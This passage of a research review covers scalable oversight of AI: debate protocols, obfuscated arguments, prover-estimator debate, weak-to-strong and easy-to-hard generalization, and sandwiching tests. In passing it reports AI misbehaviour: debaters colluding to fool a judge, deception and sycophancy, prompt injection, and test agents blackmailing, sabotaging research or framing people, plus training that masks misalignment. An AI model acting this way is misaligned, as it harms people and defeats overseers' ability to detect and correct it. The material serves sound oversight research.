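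The judges also followed critics who were wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of the drop arises because critics make mistakes on harder questions, but the researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges accepting a better classifier's answers without checking them. That is harmless while the critic's goal is accuracy, but it becomes a weakness once training rewards the critic for winning. A commenter similarly objected that a critic free to agree is more like the judge's assistant than an opponent in a debate.

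*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that people are better judges of debates than weak AI models are. It also reviews earlier experiments on QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. In those experiments, short debates didn't improve judges' accuracy, but debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Some of the early successes may therefore show that debaters are good at finding relevant passages, which is easier than explaining a difficult argument.

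### Flaws that nobody can find

All these experiments used problems where a critic can often point to the mistake. But when Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They described this in *Debate update* (2020) as the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

A dishonest debater can defend a wrong answer without knowing where the error is. It can repeatedly choose and argue for supporting claims that would probably be true if the answer were right, but that each have about a 50 percent chance of being true if it is wrong. After ten such claims, the chance that all of them are true is only about 1 in 1,000 if the answer is wrong. The opponent can then be almost certain that at least one claim is false, but has no better than even odds of being right when it challenges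 any particular one.

Mathematics provides a cleaner example, because a fast test can show that a very large number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that each range contains none. The opponent knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false. But to say which, it would have to factor the number, which can be so hard that widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to do it.

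The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can look the same. Suppose one argument has 1,000 correct steps and another has 999 correct steps and one wrong step. If the judge checks one step at random, the second argument passes 99.9 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 950 steps, so the debate would save almost no work.

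### Rewarding good probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the critic's task so that it no longer has to find the error:

1. The *prover* makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that support it.
2. The *estimator* gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and bets that its probability is too high or too low.
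4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's mistakes, including inconsistencies between one round's estimates and the next. The estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's.

In the example of the prime number, suppose the prover uses four ranges and exactly one of them contains a factor. The estimator says that the main claim is false and gives each of the four smaller claims a 75 percent chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, because one of the four must be false. In simplified form, a bet that a probability is too low pays the truth (1 or 0) minus the estimate. If the prover can't tell which range contains the factor, its average gain is

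0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Betting the other way also averages zero. The prover can't profit from an argument whose flaw it can't find either.

Now suppose the number really is prime and a dishonest estimator gives the same figures. All four claims are true, so the honest prover gains 0.25 whichever one it picks. The scoring can therefore separate the honest argument from the obfuscated one, although any single step looks much the same in both.

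This gets harder as arguments become more fragile. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 claims all being true, a dishonest estimator can reject it while giving each claim a probability of 99.9 percent. The honest prover then gains only 0.001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

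The paper's example is a drug that works according to two thirds of the published studies. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the majority verdict has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong. For a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000.

### What the theorem proves and assumes

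Let d be the number of levels in the argument. If the prover has a stable argument and knows the answers to all its parts, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that limits the prover's average reward to about

(share of main claims the prover gets right) / ρ^(d+1)

A prover that is wrong about a fifth of the questions thus loses about a fifth of the reward it could have guaranteed itself. Only the lower limit requires stability. Without a stable argument, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't win on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety.

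The main theorem was corrected in July 2026 because its original definition of stability was faulty. The corrected version still has demanding assumptions. The prover and the estimator must have similar knowledge, and the person who judges the final small claim must be right. Training must also find a suitable estimator. The proof shows that one exists, but constructs it with a procedure that needs the true answers, so developers can't run it. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. That factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten.

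The guarantee covers average rewards, so individual debates can still go wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol with worst-case guarantees. It uses a stronger standard, which requires the right strategy to be best whatever the opponent does.

Barnes, who helped identify the problem, thinks the theorem leaves most of it unsolved. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she praises the technical work but objects that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The difficulty was to accept long honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects every fragile argument also rejects many honest ones. Irving largely agrees. How much this matters depends on how often true conclusions in fields like safety research have several independent lines of support, which the theorem can't establish.

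### Questions without an answer key

The experiments on mathematics, code and logic provide good evidence that a critic can help a weaker judge, even a much weaker one, when the error comes down to something the judge can check. In the logic tests, debate made Gemini 3 Flash a considerably better judge of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, even though Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the problems by itself and Pro solved 62.5 percent.

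Some answers to questions without an answer key contain errors of this kind. A critic of the confident answer about diet and heart attacks could point out that none of the three cited trials counted heart attacks. A hurried doctor could confirm this by checking the trials, without knowing what a ten-year study would find.

Research proposals are harder because a critic can find something to object to in almost any of them. It might say that an experiment has a confounding factor, an outside influence that could produce the same result. The judge must then decide whether the problem is fatal or trivial, which may take the judgment that the judge lacked in the first place. One real error is usually enough to reject a mathematical proof, but the reward for a proposal may depend on which objections sound serious. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive or flattering arguments may be much harder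 to tell from sound ones in such fields.

Answer keys also helped the researchers design the debates. Kenton and colleagues knew their word limits worked because they could measure accuracy. On research proposals, too loose a limit might let the critic fool the judge, and too tight a limit might keep the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. The solver's and critic's rewards wouldn't reveal either problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. But strong models did poorly in *TASTE*, which makes this doubtful for safety research, so developers would probably need expert audits to tune the debate as well as to monitor it.

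A critic also can't correct a bias that the judge brings to every debate. Irving and colleagues worried from the start that people might believe whatever they want to hear. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving gives the example of automated safety research, where people like to think a new safety scheme will work. Debate also needs both models to try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that two misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before models are misaligned enough to do that.

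## Can a reward learned on checkable questions be trusted on uncheckable ones?

Developers could train an evaluator only on questions with known answers, then use it to score answers to questions that nobody can check. This assumes the evaluator applies the same standard where no one can correct it.

The new questions may be of the same kind as the training questions but harder, as when an evaluator trained on school algebra scores olympiad solutions. The standard for a good answer hasn't changed, because each step must still follow from the one before. Developers would also like to use such evaluators on other kinds of question, such as research proposals. A proposal can be free of errors and still not be worth pursuing, so success on harder mathematics is weak evidence that an evaluator can judge proposals.

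### Harder problems of the same kind

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained evaluators on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, with labels showing which steps were right. They then applied the evaluators to levels 4 and 5, for which they supplied only the questions.

One use was *weighted voting*, in which the policy writes many solutions to a problem and each final answer receives the combined scores of the solutions that reach it. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter policy got 52.5 percent of a 500-problem test right, while an ordinary majority vote among 256 solutions reached at most 46.0 percent. Some of that difference comes from the larger number of solutions, but weighted voting also beat majority voting when both used the same number, especially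 on the hard problems.

They also used the evaluator as a reward to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. Some runs used PPO, and others used DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO, easy problems, answer key only | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
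| PPO, all problems, evaluator added | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO, easy problems, evaluator added | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO, all problems, evaluator added | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

The best overall score, 34.0 percent, beat the 33.0 percent of an earlier policy trained on all five levels. But nearly all of the gain came from easy problems. On the test's 262 hard problems, accuracy rose from 14.9 to 16.0 percent, or three more correct answers. DPO got the same result without training on any hard problems, and did worse when Sun and colleagues added them. With a different set of training solutions, PPO solved seven more hard problems instead of three. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an evaluator trained on easy problems can pick out better solutions to hard ones, but much weaker evidence that it can be used to train a policy to solve them.

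An evaluator can do worse on harder problems because their solutions have more steps, even if each step is no harder to judge. If it judges each step correctly 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will judge every step correctly in about 90 percent of five-step solutions but only about 67 percent of twenty-step solutions.

Later studies found less transfer, though mostly in models that produce answers. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using the formula

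P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

Researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped mostly on groups of similar difficulty. As the difficulty gap grew, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model.

Kordi and colleagues suspect that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they relied on human ideas of difficulty. In MATH, for example, the number of steps in a solution had almost no correlation with how hard the problem was for models (−0.08). This criticism applies less to Sun and colleagues, whose policy initially solved 44 percent of the easy problems and 15 percent of the hard ones, so the levels did reflect difficulty for that model. Kordi and colleagues also trained models to imitate correct answers and did not test evaluators.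 *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning on easier problems failed to carry over to harder ones, but this result was also about policies, not evaluators.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested an evaluator more directly by having a calibrated judge score answers to hard mathematics problems without the answer key. The policy they trained on the judge's scores gained 4.1 points on the hardest level of the test, which could be chance (p = 0.07), and it learned more slowly than a policy trained with the key. So an evaluator probably remains useful but becomes less accurate on harder problems of the same kind.

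### When some of the labels are wrong

Sun and colleagues assumed that people label the easy questions correctly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when a supervisor labels every question but gets some of them wrong. They used small models in place of human supervisors:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels.
2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included.
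3. Train a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the best achievable result.

The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, which here means the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the best achievable accuracy that the student closes. A student can surpass its supervisor because it may have already learned the relevant concept during its earlier training to predict text. The labels then only need to identify that concept.

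On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to over 40 percent when supervisor and student were closer in size. Students did worst at reward modelling, where they predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. They usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent.

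Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favoured confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. This helped on the language tasks, raising recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 percent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. No method they tried worked well on all three kinds of task.

Students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy at reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the performance gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student must not train on its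 labels for too long.

Better methods can recover much more. Anthropic had nine AI agents search for ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. In 800 combined hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents recovered 97 percent of the gap on a chat dataset. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers.

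However, calculating the recovered gap requires correct labels, so developers couldn't run this search on questions that nobody can answer. They would have to find a method on checkable questions and hope that it still worked on the others. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has a related difficulty. Its strong model identifies which questions need the weak supervisor's labels, but the classifier that makes this decision may become unreliable if stronger models are deceptive.

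### Questions of another kind

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, separated the effect of wrong labels from the effect of new questions. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on the dataset used for training and on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

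On the original dataset, the plainly trained reward models were on average 1.0 percentage point less accurate than models of the same size trained on correct labels. On the other datasets, the shortfall was 6.4 points, and about 5.2 of those would have remained even if the original labels had all been correct. The change of dataset therefore reduced accuracy much more than the weak supervisor's mistakes did.

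Some of that damage may come from differences in what the two datasets' labellers wanted, rather than from a failure of the evaluator. Le and colleagues reduced the shortfall to 5.5 points with a penalty that kept the reward model's internal activity close to that of the original language model. The penalty removed most of the part caused by weak labels but left the rest.

These datasets all contained ordinary chatbot answers, which are much more alike than mathematics problems and research proposals are. In *TASTE*, several models that did very well on other tasks were close to chance at predicting which proposals researchers preferred.

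Studies of alignment training provide further evidence about transfer, though they concern how models behave, not how accurately they judge. In the most encouraging study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and complying with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them on three to five benchmarks.

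For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not seen. The selected methods reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of a separate set of audits, in which another AI model invented new scenarios. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of about 150 scored methods.

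The variety of benchmarks mattered a lot. In the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, one team of agents optimized a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the distance to a perfect score on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0 percent of the distance on a second benchmark and widened it by 11.9 percent on a third. Three teams that each optimized a different benchmark for harmful requests barely changed the scores on the other benchmarks.

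Even with several benchmarks, higher scores eventually stopped helping. In audits for deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced this to 5.4, while the winning method reduced it to 5.7.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which training improved test results without fixing the wider problem. In the tests, an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 percent of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. The rate fell to 3 percent when the examples also showed good ethical reasoning, and to about 1 percent with more examples of this kind.

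However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas lowered the rate on the original test as much as the largest set of test-like examples did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced the best overall result on the audits.

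The two studies are compatible. In both, narrow training carried over badly, while training on varied benchmarks and on examples with reasons carried over better. But the researchers knew which training had worked only because they could score the separate audits.

Some people expect that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also make models good at tasks nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if this transfer were predictable, developers wouldn't need to evaluate the uncheckable tasks, but establishing that it is predictable requires some way of evaluating performance on them.

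### Testing with an expert held back

Developers can test transfer on questions that their supervisors can't judge but someone else can. This is called *sandwiching*, because the model's knowledge lies between that of the supervisors and that of the experts. For medical advice, it would work as follows:

1. Choose questions on which the model knows more than people without medical training, but specialists can still judge the answers reliably.
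2. Have people without medical training supervise the model, using whatever method is under test, such as debate or an evaluator trained on easier questions.
3. Keep the specialists and their judgments out of training.
4. Have the specialists score the finished model's answers.
5. Compare the result with supervision by untrained people alone, and with supervision by the specialists themselves.

Suppose 55 percent of answers are good when untrained people supervise alone, 70 percent with the new method and 80 percent when specialists supervise. The method has recovered 15 points of the 25-point gap, or 60 percent. Burns and colleagues' experiment has the same structure, with a small model in place of the untrained people and withheld correct labels in place of the specialists.

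Experts also have to stay out of method development. If researchers try fifty methods and keep the one experts rate highest, those experts have in effect helped train the model. Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct labels many times while developing their methods, so they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later.

A method that passes may still fail on questions that no expert can answer. One reason is that the model has probably read a lot of expert writing, so the supervisors may only need to get it to answer as a specialist would. For a question beyond every specialist, there is no such writing to learn from. Burns and colleagues call a version of this problem "pretraining leakage" and warn that it may make their results look too good.

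The test also can't detect mistakes that the specialists share. If 10 percent of the answers they approve are wrong, a method can close the whole gap between amateurs and specialists and still reproduce all of those errors. Sandwiching therefore measures how well a method raises amateur judgment to expert level. It doesn't directly test whether a method can go beyond expert judgment, though several successes in different fields would make that more plausible.

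### A failure that checkable questions don't reveal

An evaluator may have learned to recognize what convinces people instead of what is true. On questions with known answers, the truth convinces careful people, so this evaluator gives the same scores as one that learned to recognize the truth. The two reporters in *Eliciting latent knowledge* give matching answers on such questions for the same reason.

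A good score on more questions of the same sort does little to distinguish the two kinds of evaluator. Suppose they would disagree on only one checkable question in 1,000. A test with 500 questions has a 61 percent chance of including none of those. The evaluators might still disagree on a third of the answers to questions that nobody can check, and developers would see no sign of it.

To tell the evaluators apart, developers need answers that are convincing but wrong, or right but unconvincing. They could collect these by giving people a few minutes to judge answers and then establishing the truth with an answer key or a long expert review. They would train the evaluator only on answers where the quick verdict was correct, and keep the others for testing:

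| Answer | Used for | Score if the evaluator learned truth | Score if it learned what convinces people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right and convincing | Training | High | High |
| Wrong and unconvincing | Training | Low | Low |
| Right but unconvincing | Testing | High | Low |
| Wrong but convincing | Testing | Low | High |

In the diet example, the confident answer A and the cautious answer B would make a good test pair. If an evaluator that learned truth rates the right answer higher in 80 percent of such pairs, and one that learned persuasiveness does so in 20 percent, then 20 pairs are enough to tell them apart with an error rate well below 1 percent.

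Burns and colleagues also measured how often students repeated their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer than smaller ones, even though the training rewarded imitation, and the confidence term reduced copying further. This is some of the best evidence that a capable evaluator might learn the intended standard from imperfect labels.

This may not hold for human supervisors, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. A large model is unlikely to have learned how a particular small model goes wrong, so those mistakes may be hard to imitate. But future models will probably be very good at predicting people's opinions, including mistaken ones, and may learn those opinions as easily as the truth.

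The test also covers only mistakes that someone has already discovered. An evaluator could pass by predicting what people would conclude after a long review, then fail on questions where even a long review misleads them. Developers could check for this by having an evaluator score answers to open questions, recording what experts currently believe, and waiting for the outcomes. The elliptic-curve puzzle was once an open question of this kind, and the best available explanation turned out to be wrong.

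The informative cases would be those where the experts were wrong. An evaluator that only predicts expert opinion gets all of these wrong, while one that tracks the truth should get some right. A noisy evaluator would also get some right by luck, so developers would have to check that the evaluator they are testing doesn't make as many new mistakes where the experts were correct. Such cases may be rare, and the outcomes may not be known for years.

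A faster experiment could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method for detecting reward-seeking. Researchers would train two copies of an evaluator, each on its own set of fictional documents. Both sets would describe the same evidence for a claim, but most experts would accept the claim in one set and reject it in the other. If the copies gave very different scores to the same answer, the evaluator would be relying heavily on expert opinion. Some difference would be reasonable, because expert opinion is itself evidence. The results would be easiest to interpret for claims that the evaluator could verify itself, such as the claim that a short proof is valid, because expert opinion should make almost no difference there. For a research proposal, nobody knows how large a difference would be reasonable.
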